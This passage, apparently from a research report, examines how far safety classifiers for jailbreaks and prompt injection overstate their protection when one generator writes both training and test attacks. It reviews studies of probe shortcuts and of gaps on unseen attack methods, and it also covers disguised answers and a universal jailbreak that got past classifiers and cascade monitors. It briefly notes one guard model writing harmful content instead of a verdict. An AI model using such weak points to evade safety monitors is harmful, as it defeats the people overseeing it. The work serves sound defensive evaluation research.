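If one run misses the fault, it is probably the hard one, so a second run will probably miss it too. Another method might miss the first fault 90% of the time and the second 10%. It is no better on average, but running each method once misses the fault only $0.1 \times 0.9 = 9\%$ of the time.

Littlewood and colleagues prove both results in general. Repeating one procedure never does better than independence predicts, and it does worse whenever some faults are harder to find than others. Two different procedures do better than independence predicts if the faults that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other.

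A gap in a classifier's coverage reaches users when training doesn't fix it and the test doesn't reveal it. If the training and test data came from unrelated sources, both would have to lack the same kind of attack for this to happen. But when one generator produces both sets, any kind of attack missing from training is missing from the test for the same reason, so the test can't reveal the gap.

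Feedback can also make the two sources more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in debugging. Removing faults makes each version of a program more reliable, but it may also make the versions less diverse. Something similar can happen if a developer adds every successful human attack to the generator's prompt and then uses the generator to write a new test. The classifier improves, but the new test misses the kinds of attack that those attackers missed.

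### How much a second argument adds

Safety engineers often have to justify a claim with several arguments, each with its own evidence and assumptions. The safety case for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, used two arguments for its reactor protection software. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) calculates how much confidence a second argument adds.

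Their first argument rests on tests, and it assumes that the test cases represent real use. Let $\alpha$ be the doubt that remains because the test is finite, and $a$ the chance that the assumption is false. If we cautiously treat the claim as false whenever the assumption is, the total doubt is at most

$$\alpha(1-a) + a .$$

For a same-generator test, $a$ is the chance that the generator's attacks do not represent real ones. With $\alpha = a = 0.1$, the doubt is 19% and the confidence 81%. A larger test reduces $\alpha$ but not $a$, so no test of any size can raise the confidence above 90%.

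A second argument of the same strength helps only if its assumption can hold when the first one fails. In one of their examples, the confidence depends on how often both assumptions are false together:

| Chance that both assumptions are false | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 10% (they always fail together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% (as often as under independence) | 89.1% |

In the top row, the second argument adds nothing. Two test sets from one generator come close to this case because both rely on the same assumption, that the generator's attacks are representative. The figures are lower bounds under cautious assumptions, and Bloomfield and Littlewood warn that the terms in their formulas would be very hard to estimate.

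Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied a closer parallel to shared labelling errors. They combined a long test of a program with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. The test needs an "oracle", a procedure that decides whether each output is correct. Both the oracle and the specification may be wrong. For a classifier, the test labels serve as the oracle and the constitution serves as the specification.

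In one calculation, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the program passes both the proof and all 4,602 test cases. If the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, the remaining doubt about the claim is 0.00022. If the two are always wrong together, the same evidence leaves a doubt of 0.098. A same-generator test is near the high end of this range, because its labels come from the same rules as the training labels, and from the same model's reading of those rules.

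Less extreme assumptions give a more encouraging result. In another example, the proof and the test each leave a doubt of 0.12. Combining them reduces the doubt to 0.045, though multiplying the two doubts would have given 0.014.

Littlewood and Wright also found cases in which favorable evidence lowers confidence. In one, 17,921 tests without a failure reduce confidence in a program from 99.6% to 66.8%, because a record that clean could mean the oracle is broken. They found these cases by searching for suitable numbers and do not claim that real experts hold such beliefs. Still, their reasoning suggests that a near-perfect score on a same-generator test is a reason to check the labels.

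People who write safety cases for AI models face the same difficulty. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines part of an argument that a model is safe from misuse for cyberattacks, where several independent claims must all hold. It concludes that very high confidence would be hard to reach even for the individual claims, and suggests that several diverse arguments for the same claim might help. On Bloomfield and Littlewood's figures, the benefit depends on what the arguments have in common.

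### When the gap is small

None of this proves that the gap is large for any real classifier. The example had a 17.6-point gap because its numbers put one there, and the same formula shows when the gap would be negligible. Let $V = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |q_i - p_i|$, the share of test attacks that would have to change kind for the test to match reality. Then

$$|D_{\text{test}} - D_{\text{real}}| \le V \times (r_{\max} - r_{\min}).$$

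In the example, $V$ is 0.34 and the detection rates range from 30% to 99%, so the gap could be at most 0.34 × 69 ≈ 23.5 points. If either $V$ or the range of detection rates is close to zero, the gap is too. A classifier that catches every kind equally well has no gap, whatever the test's mixture. Eckhardt and Lee found the same condition for independent failures.

Better generators can reduce both factors. Liu and colleagues note that developers can balance the classes in synthetic data, for example by adding more text in rare languages. Developers rarely have that control over real data. Suppose the developer in the example broadens the generator so that the five kinds make up 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of its attacks. After retraining, the classifier catches 98%, 96%, 96%, 94% and 90% of these kinds, respectively. Its test score is 95.7% and its real detection rate is 95.1%.

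The test score has fallen 2 points from 97.8%, while real protection has risen 15 points. A developer who compared the two classifiers by their scores, each on its own generator's test, would keep the old one. A fair comparison requires testing both classifiers on the same attacks, preferably from a source that produced neither training set.

A classifier can also catch kinds of attack it never trained on. For example, an output classifier may not need to recognise coded vocabulary in a request if the assistant answers in plain words. The detection rate for a missing kind could then be 90% instead of 30%, and the coverage gap would matter little. Retraining on more varied attacks may help a classifier generalise in this way, which is the best argument for a broad generator.

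But a developer judges a generator's breadth by their own list of attack kinds, and a test from the same generator can't measure either factor in the bound. It contains no information about which attacks real attackers choose, and no examples of the kinds the generator never writes. The gap could be 1 point or 20, and measuring it requires attacks from another source. Fomin's experiments used each dataset in turn as that other source, and found that the standard tests had overstated the classifiers' ability to separate attacks from harmless prompts by 8 to 16.5 points.

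## How far scores fall when the data comes from another source

Fomin, who works for the security vendor Zenity, released his study in February 2026 and later revised it. His 18 datasets contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include direct requests for harmful material, jailbreaks, and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in an email or other document for an AI assistant to read and obey. The harmless prompts include general questions and 10,000 emails from Enron.

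His main classifiers are linear probes, which are logistic regressions trained on a language model's activations at the end of the user's message. A probe trains in minutes, so he could train a new one for every dataset he left out.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin tested the probes in two ways. In cross-validation, he split all the prompts at random into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, repeating until he had tested on every part. Each dataset therefore appears in both training and testing. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, he trained on all the datasets except one, which he used for testing. He merged two similar datasets, which left 17 rounds.

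The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. With Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. The probe ranked 0.4% of pairs wrongly in the first test and 8.8% in the second.

| Model that supplied the activations | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out | Reported gap (points) |
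|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The last gap should be about 16.9 points according to the two AUCs beside it, so the published figures are slightly inconsistent. The four models score almost the same in cross-validation, so a developer could not tell from those scores that two of them generalise much worse.

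Six of the datasets have an official test split, so Fomin could compare a probe trained on the same dataset with one that was not. These results are for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy on its test split | Accuracy when left out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | Attacks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
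| qualifire | Attacks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | Harmless emails | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | Attacks and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | Attacks and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The Enron row shows false-alarm rates. A probe trained on Enron emails flagged 0.8% of them, and a probe trained without them flagged 17.4%. The gaps are approximate because the two accuracy columns use different samples, and the deepset test split has only 116 prompts.

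The overall gap for Llama-3.1-8B probably understates the problem, because the probes handled several harmless datasets almost perfectly in both tests. Accuracy fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that mix malicious and harmless examples, so the gap doesn't come only from the 11 of 17 datasets that are entirely malicious or entirely harmless.

Part of the drop may come from differences in the scale of the scores. The best threshold varies from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another, and a developer has to choose one before knowing what real users will send. Differences in scale can also lower the pooled AUC, even if each probe still ranks its own test prompts well, because the pooled AUC ranks scores from 17 separately trained probes together.

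### Evidence that the probes learned the datasets

Fomin thinks the scores fell because the probes partly learned to recognise datasets. A classifier identified the source dataset with 96.6% accuracy, compared with about 6% for guessing. Its input was the output of a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses activations as a very large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. On the raw activations, accuracy was still 89.1%.

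His measure of a shortcut is the share of a feature's weight that survives when a dataset is missing. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ after training on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight without dataset $i$, then the retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention falls below one half. This is a strict rule because retention is the minimum across rounds, so one low round is enough. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B (28%) and 22 for Gemma-3-27B (44%). These shares depend on the cutoff, and for Llama a cutoff of 0.3 gives 14% while 0.7 gives 56%.

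Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts would have passed a simpler check because they were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones. One of them kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was missing.

Shortcuts may still not be the cause of the drop, and Fomin does not claim that they are. When he deleted all 14, the AUC changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information.

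He also tried seven standard remedies, and none came close to closing the gap. Training the probe against an opponent that predicts the dataset raised leave-one-dataset-out accuracy by 0.4 points, but the results varied from run to run. Giving small datasets more weight lowered accuracy by 0.5 or 1.0 points, depending on the formula, and balancing the attack categories lowered it by 0.8. Balancing malicious and harmless prompts made almost no difference. Deleting the shortcut features on Gemma raised accuracy the most, by 0.7 points.

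The seventh remedy was to remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Accuracy fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions barely changed it. Fomin concludes that information about the source partly overlaps with information about harm. This makes sense for some of his datasets. If one consists of attacks hidden in emails, removing every sign that a prompt is an email also removes context that a detector needs.

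Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested whether probes respond to meaning. They trained each probe on one malicious and one harmless dataset, and the probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same pair. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each malicious question with something harmless and keep the rest of the sentence, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless questions.

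When GPT-4o reworded the harmless questions so that they no longer followed the original phrasing, accuracy rose again to between 83% and 100%. The probes had learned how malicious questions are phrased in those datasets. On the original test, a classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes, usually with over 95% accuracy.

Wang and colleagues found much larger drops than Fomin did on malicious datasets that the probes had not trained on. Their probes for Llama-3.1-8B detected 15% or 42% of the prompts in AdvBench, a collection of plain harmful requests, depending on which malicious dataset they had trained on. Fomin's probe for the same model detected 91%. On HarmBench, a similar collection, Wang and colleagues' probes detected 8% or 29%, and Fomin's detected 43%.

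The main difference is probably that Fomin trained on many more sources. However, his probe had HarmBench in its training data when he tested it on AdvBench, and vice versa. When he left both out of training, detection across the two fell from 71% to 45%. Leave-one-dataset-out testing can therefore overstate performance if the training data includes a dataset very similar to the held-out one.

### Larger safety classifiers on new prompts

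Most developers use fine-tuned language models as safety classifiers. These models are much larger than probes and might rely less on superficial patterns. Young (2025) tested ten of them in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, using 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 that he created for the study. Many of the new prompts present a harmful request as business or research work. The best model overall, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, got 91.0% of the public prompts right and 33.8% of the new ones.

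According to the study's totals, 500 of the public prompts (38%) were harmless, but only 10 of the new ones (7%) were. A model that never flagged anything would therefore score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, so accuracy can drop by 31 points without any failure to generalise. This difference explains only a small part of Qwen3Guard's gap. Its scores imply that it caught at least 85% of the public attacks and at most 36% of the new ones.

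Young suspects that the public prompts were in the models' training data. But the new set also contains different kinds of attack, so the experiment can't separate the effect of memorised prompts from that of attack types missing from the training data. The new set is also small, with a margin of error of about 8 points.

IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 lost only 6.5 points, but it seems to have been weak on the public set already, since Young reports detection rates of 3% to 50% on the new prompts. On some prompts, it also wrote harmful content instead of returning a verdict.

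*GuardNet* (2026), a paper on small classifiers for prompt injection and jailbreaks, reports an even larger drop. The detector protectai-v2 had a perfect F1 score on a test that overlapped with public data and a score of zero on 200 unseen prompts from JBB-Behaviors. The paper treats this as evidence of memorisation. A simpler explanation is that the detector was built to catch prompt injection, while JBB-Behaviors consists of plain requests, half of them harmful. In Fomin's tests, the same detector caught every attempt to extract a password but no direct harmful requests.

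Removing known overlap between training and test data can also change scores very little. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that some of the test material for its compact safety classifier had also appeared in training. Rescoring the model without that material lowered detection on the most affected test set from 80.6% to 78.4%, because the removal eliminated a whole attack category that the model handled almost perfectly. No other score changed by more than 1.7 points.

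Those checks only deal with leaked examples, so a clean result says little about the effect of a shared generator.

### From synthetic training data to real text

The studies so far changed the dataset, which also changed the subject, format and labelling rules. Two other studies are closer to the situation of a developer who trains a classifier on synthetic data and then uses it with real users.

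In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to recognise conversations in which an AI model's answer could have serious consequences, such as a request for medical advice. This task differs from detecting misuse, but the method is similar. GPT-4o first wrote pairs of high-stakes and low-stakes situations, then messages that people in those situations might send. The team varied the messages' tone, length, style and language, and removed those whose label could be guessed from particular words, leaving about 8,000 for training.

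The team tested the probes on six outside datasets, only one of them synthetic, including medical reports, doctor-patient conversations, and social media posts about mental health. Word frequencies in these datasets differed from the training data far more than those in held-out synthetic messages did. The best probes still had an average AUC above 0.91, about the same as medium-sized language models that the team had prompted or fine-tuned for the task. A classifier based on word counts did much worse, so the probes had learned more than vocabulary.

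A classifier with an AUC of 0.91 can still perform poorly at the thresholds that matter for blocking. With false positives on 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could work alone if false alarms directly affected users, though probes could pick out conversations for a stronger model to check.

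The test was also not fully independent of the generator. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so a classifier could score well by learning GPT-4o's idea of "high-stakes". Team members annotated 20 examples from each dataset to check the labels. They agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time and with each other 78%, which suggests the labels were reasonable. But the team had already discarded test examples that GPT-4o had labelled ambiguous, which probably made the test easier than real traffic.

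Training on as few as 32 examples from the target setting clearly improved the probes. Even with 256 such examples, probes trained on both real and synthetic data did better than probes trained on the real examples alone. A developer with a little labelled traffic may therefore do best to add some of it to the synthetic training data and keep the rest for testing.

In their study of Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues trained one type of probe only on short prompts, and it missed 88% of attacks that came with a very long context, mostly computer code. After they added long prompts to the training data, the same type of probe missed 1.3% of these attacks, while its miss rate on short attacks barely changed, from 10.0% to 9.4%. The 1.3% may understate the miss rate on long attacks from other sources if the same procedure built the long prompts for training and testing.

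Long prompts are also hard for models that never trained on the probe's data. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, working only from written instructions, missed 55% of the long attacks and 11% of the short ones. So a drop on new data doesn't necessarily mean that a classifier learned something specific to its training source. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much, but Kramár and colleagues got most of the improvement with only short training prompts by changing how the probe combines information across the text. The new version missed 3.0% of the long attacks.

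*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* also reports that a small classifier trained on filtered synthetic data matched or beat larger models on safety benchmarks. This shows that synthetic data can produce a competitive classifier, but comparing classifiers doesn't measure how far each one's score falls when the data comes from another source.

### Changing only the generator

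No published experiment appears to train a safety classifier on one generator's data and test it on another's while keeping the policy, subjects and attack styles the same. The closest evidence comes from work on detecting machine-written text, where researchers do change only the generator.

*Detecting the Machine* (2026) tested how well detectors trained on text from ChatGPT recognised text from five other language models. Changing the subject matter lowered scores far more than changing the generator. One detector, RoBERTa, had an AUC between 0.976 and 0.993 on all five models when the subject matter stayed the same. Another, DeBERTa, fell to between 0.499 and 0.607 on a different set of questions, whichever model had written the answers.

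*LLMTrace* (2025), a paper introducing a collection of machine-written text, left all models from one family, such as Llama or Mistral, out of training and then tested on that family. F1 fell by less than 1.5 points. But in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026), detectors trained on text from the Qwen or Solar models did poorly on text from Llama. Text from Qwen and Solar is similar in style, while Llama's differs from both. Here too, the largest drops came from changing the dataset, with accuracy as low as 57% on news articles after training on abstracts.

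These results only partly apply to safety classifiers. A detector of machine-written text is meant to learn the style of language models, but a safety classifier should ignore that style. If detectors transfer well because different models write alike, a safety classifier that relies on machine style could also score well on data from a second generator but fail on text written by people.

Research on benchmarks for language models also suggests that machine-written tests are too easy. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025) compares model-written versions of benchmarks with the human originals. Human raters often judged the model-written questions valid, sometimes more so than the originals, but the questions were easier for models. In *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025), the correlation between synthetic and human-written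 tests depended on which models wrote the synthetic questions. It was 0.276 for questions from GPT-4.1-mini and 0.743 for questions from a group of models.

A clean experiment would start with one written policy and one list of subjects and attack styles. Two generators, A and B, would each write a training set and a test set from them. The experimenter would train one classifier on each training set and run both classifiers on both tests. Let $D_{AB}$ be the detection rate of the classifier that trained on A's data and took B's test, and define the other three rates in the same way. The advantage of sharing a generator is then

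$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(D_{AA} - D_{BA}) + (D_{BB} - D_{AB})\big].$$

Each bracket compares two classifiers on the same test, so a harder test does not count as a failure to generalise. Adding the brackets also cancels any general advantage of one training set over the other. The table gives invented results and adds a third test, which people wrote from the same policy.

| Training data | Test from A | Test from B | Human-written test |
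|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 96% | 85% | 80% |
| From B | 88% | 93% | 82% |

Here $H$ is 8 points. A developer who trained only on A would have seen a drop of 11 points, and one who trained only on B would have seen a drop of 5. The drops differ because B's test is harder.

The experimenter should set each classifier's threshold on the same real harmless conversations, so that both have the same false-positive rate. Experts who do not know which generator wrote each example should label the tests, because otherwise a shared misreading of the policy would go unnoticed. With 10,000 independent attacks per test, the sampling error on each difference would be about 0.3 points. Results can also vary between training runs, so the experimenter should train each classifier several times.

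A generator includes its prompts and rules as well as its language model, so one version of the experiment should change only the model and another should change the prompts too. Developers may already have suitable data. For example, 74 open language models each wrote pairs of risky and harmless examples to train *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a safety classifier for AI agents. Its developers could leave one family of models out of the training data at a time and test on that family's examples.

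If $H$ were close to zero and both classifiers did well on the human-written test, developers would have little reason to worry about using one generator for both training and test data. If $H$ were close to zero but both classifiers did badly on it, the two generators would probably have the same gaps, and adding a second one would not help.

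## Testing with unseen attack methods or a second generator

A developer can look for shared gaps without recruiting attackers by leaving some attack methods out of the training data and testing the classifier on those, or by having a different language model write the test. Both are easy enough to repeat for every new version of a classifier, but each removes only part of what the training and test data share.

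### Holding out attack methods

Sharma and colleagues tested their chemical-weapons system on the 5,681 attempts whose methods the training augmentation never used. Some are entirely new jailbreaks, and others are attacks the team designed to get past classifiers.

Comparing a classifier's catch rates on familiar and unseen attack methods shows how much it relies on recognising particular methods. If it catches 98% of attacks that use familiar methods and 97% of those that use unseen ones, it has probably learned to recognise the harmful request itself. If it catches only 70% of the attacks that use unseen methods, it has mostly learned to recognise the familiar methods.

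Without classifiers, 86% of the attacks succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 4.4% with classifiers. The 86% is high partly because the team had already discarded attacks that failed to get a useful answer from a helpful-only model.

Anthropic's web post and the paper describe the attacks behind these figures differently. The post gives the 86% and 4.4% for 10,000 synthetically generated prompts. The paper says that the system refused over 95% of "held-out" attempts, which suggests the smaller set of 5,681. An appendix adds that the system blocked 96.7% of a set of 10,000, so at most 3.3% of those attacks can have succeeded. The 4.4% is higher than that, so it probably comes from the 5,681 held-out attempts. Neither document confirms this, and a change to the system between two runs could also explain the difference.

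If the 4.4% does refer to the held-out attempts, about 250 of them succeeded. At most 330 of all 10,000 attacks succeeded, so at most 80 of the other 4,319 did, or 1.9%. In that case, unseen methods worked more than twice as often as the rest, but the detection rate fell by only about 2.5 points. This drop is small compared with those in the previous section, where a change of source also changed the subject matter and the labelling rules.

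The margin of error on the 4.4% is larger than the error bars Sharma and colleagues calculated. They treated every attempt as independent, which gives about half a percentage point either way for 5,681 attempts, but attempts that use the same method tend to succeed or fail together. If the set contained 50 methods with equal numbers of attempts, and the success rate varied between methods with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error would be $10/\sqrt{50} \approx 1.4$ points and the margin would be nearly 3 points either way.

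Sharma and colleagues also found that no single transformation got answers to all ten questions, and they take this as a sign of protection against universal jailbreaks. This is weaker evidence than the detection rate, because the test used a fixed list of prompts, while a person can adjust a method after each failure. People found a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's public demo in February 2025.

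### Why output classifiers did better on the unseen set

The output classifiers did better on unseen methods, although we would expect any classifier to do worse on them. Sharma and colleagues offer two explanations.

Only the requests in the test set were unseen. The team held out ways of disguising a question, but an output classifier never reads the question. If someone asks in an unfamiliar code and the assistant replies in plain English, the reply looks much like the harmful answers in the training data, so the set wasn't really held out for the output classifier.

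The other explanation is that the held-out attacks more often damaged the assistant's answers. A model that has to decode a strange request while following odd formatting instructions may write something garbled, and Sharma and colleagues suspect that the classifier is more likely to flag garbled answers. This is a hypothesis based on preliminary experiments.

Later measurements show that attacks can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4 that split up the request and disguise the answer. The model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, fell from 74.2% without the attacks to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other.

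Attacks that damage the model's answer are easier to catch and less useful to the attacker, but a detection rate counts them the same as any others. Suppose 600 of 1,000 attacks damage the answer and the classifier catches 99% of them, but only 90% of the other 400. The overall rate is 95.4%, but the 90% matters more to the developer. Reporting the two groups separately would show both rates. It would also help with a concern that Cunningham and colleagues raise, that attackers can probably find new attacks that do less damage, since the damage varies so much between attacks.

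To test an output classifier on unseen attack methods, a developer would have to leave some ways of disguising the answer out of the training data. This matters because attackers later got past the original design by disguising answers.

### How new an unseen method is

Sharma and colleagues trained the input classifier to block any attempt to set up coded communication. They wrapped each conversation in instructions to flag ciphers and invented languages whatever the hidden content, so the classifier may well catch a cipher that was not in its training data. This protection is useful, though it also blocks people who are playing with codes for fun. Catching a new cipher would tell us little about how the classifier would handle an attack unlike any in its training data. Related training data also helped Fomin's probes, which detected one collection of harmful requests better when a similar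 collection stayed in training.

A stricter test would hold out whole families of attacks. The developer would remove every cipher attack from the training data, retrain the classifier, and test it on cipher attacks, then do the same for role-play and for slow multi-turn attacks. The lowest of these detection rates is the best available guess at the rate for a family nobody on the team has thought of. Another strict test would use only attack methods that became public after the team finished the training data.

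Even these tests start from a list of attack methods the developer drew up. In Anthropic's case, the same team chose the methods for both training and testing, and the ten questions and the constitution stayed the same throughout. The test can therefore show whether a classifier handles new variations on attacks the team knows about, but not how many kinds of attack are missing from the list.

Larger classifiers did better on unseen attack methods. When Sharma and colleagues trained input classifiers from Claude models of five sizes on the same amount of data, the performance gap between familiar and unseen methods shrank as size increased. At a fixed detection rate, larger classifiers also generally raised fewer false alarms on chemistry exam questions.

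Large classifiers take a lot of compute to run, however, so developers have looked for ways to use them less. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' systems, a model about a third of the size reads every exchange and passes roughly 10% of them to the larger one. An attack that the small model misses never reaches the large one. The team set the small model's threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks in its internal red-teaming data, which are all known attacks. If smaller models generalise less well, new attack methods are most likely to get past this kind of system at its first stage.

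### How alike different models' mistakes are

A second generator helps only if its gaps differ from the first one's. The best evidence on this is indirect and comes from studies of whether language models give the same wrong answers to exam questions.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often every pair of models on two public leaderboards chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, this happened 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% if models picked wrong answers at random. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, it was 60% compared with 33.3%.

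They also fitted a regression to find which pairs were most alike. The table shows what its coefficients imply. The Hugging Face figures are approximate because that regression includes other factors.

| Pair of models | Hugging Face (349 models) | Helm (71 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers picked at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Different companies, average accuracy | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Same company, average accuracy | 46.4% | 62.4% |
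| Same company and same architecture | 54.0% | No data on architecture |
| Different companies, both one standard deviation above average accuracy | 44.8% | 73.7% |

On Hugging Face, switching to a model from another company with a different architecture reduces agreement above chance by about a third. On Helm, switching companies reduces it by less than a tenth. Accuracy matters more there, and two strong models from different companies are more alike than two average models from the same company.

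Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that also takes account of how confident the models are. Let $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ be the probabilities that two models give to option $o$ of a question $x$ in the question set $D$. Their observed agreement is

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o).$$

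Two accurate models agree often just because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance. If $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and every question has $n$ options, this is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{n-1}, \qquad \kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

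For example, two models that are each 80% accurate on ten-option questions would agree 64.4% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 75% of the time, $\kappa_p$ is 0.30. A value of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent models of the same accuracy would.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, which developers usually use to generate synthetic data.

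Some mistakes are common to almost every model. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models it tested failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on one of those questions, and 36 of them did on six others.

This may overstate how much models share. Under the random baseline, every wrong answer is equally likely to be picked. But exam writers include some options because they look right, so two people who had never met might well pick the same wrong answer.

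Answering exam questions also differs greatly from writing attacks, which is an open-ended task. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compares answers to open-ended requests within and between models and argues that they are strikingly uniform. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They object that the original study used answers to unrelated prompts as its baseline, which makes any two answers to the same prompt look alike. Some similarity remained when they used a stricter baseline, and they leave open whether the effect is real. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, so a developer may gain some variety by having someone else write the generator's prompts, without changing the model.

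Classifiers trained on the same data can still make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared a linear probe with two fine-tuned classifiers that read text. The two text classifiers' scores correlated more closely with each other than the probe's scores did with the larger text classifier's. Averaging the probe with the larger text classifier also let fewer attacks through than averaging the two text classifiers. But if the shared training data lacks a kind of attack, none of the three has trained on it.

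### What a second generator would add

The value of testing with a second generator depends on how often it omits the same kinds of attack as the first. Suppose each generator omits 20% of the kinds that real attackers use. If the omissions are independent, both generators omit only 4% of kinds. If the second omits 60% of the kinds the first omits, both omit 12%. None of the studies above measured this overlap for attacks, and agreement on exam questions can't substitute for that measurement. But the studies do give reason to expect much more overlap than independence would produce, especially between two leading models that have learned about jailbreaks from the same published research.

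A developer could use several generators to widen coverage or to check labels, and mistakes the generators share affect these two uses differently. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. When they got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. So a vote among models is a poor way to catch a wrong label, particularly if the models come from one family, like the Qwen models that voted on Qwen3Guard's training data.

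A kind of attack gets into the test if even one generator writes it, so coverage doesn't depend on a majority. In the Colombian study, at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but 15 models guessing at random among four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time. Generators don't produce new kinds of attack through this sort of lucky guessing. Still, adding generators can only widen the pool of attacks, whereas adding voters can make the labels worse.

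The model that grades the test should also come from a different family. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice version, which has an answer key, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and Llama 51%.

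A second generator is harder to find for weapons than for most subjects. Commercial assistants usually refuse to write attacks, and a developer is unlikely to get another company's helpful-only model. The realistic choice is an open model, which may know less chemistry and write clumsier attacks. Based on Kim and colleagues' figures, though, a weaker model's mistakes should be less similar to the first generator's.

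The developer then has to decide whether to train on the new data or test on it. Goel and colleagues found that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels improved more when the two had made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after they controlled for the difference in accuracy. This suggests that a second generator's examples are worth adding to the training data, but the second generator then can't provide an independent test. With three generators, a developer could train on two and test on the third.

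### Generators that search for variety

Developers can also push a single generator to write more varied attacks. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), an early method of this kind, sets up a grid of kinds of harm and attack styles, then searches for an attack that works in each cell. This stops the generator from writing thousands of versions of the same attack. But people choose the rows and columns, so the grid leaves out any style they didn't list. The long list of subcategories behind HaloGuard's prompts has the same limit.

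A more recent approach rewards the generator for finding weaknesses. In *Forewarned is Forearmed*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained a model, the proposer, to write requests that another model, the target, handles badly. The proposer learns from a starting set of requests, then writes new ones. The team removes near-duplicates and has GPT-4o mini discard invalid requests. The target answers the rest, and a request counts as a success if the answer is unsafe. The team pairs successful requests with unsuccessful ones, trains the proposer to prefer the successful ones, and repeats the cycle.

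Li and colleagues report that this method found over 18 times as many unsafe cases for Llama-2-7b-chat as earlier methods. The success rate rose with each cycle, and the attacks did not become less varied. They targeted an assistant, but a developer could target a safety classifier instead and reward the proposer for attacks that the classifier misses.

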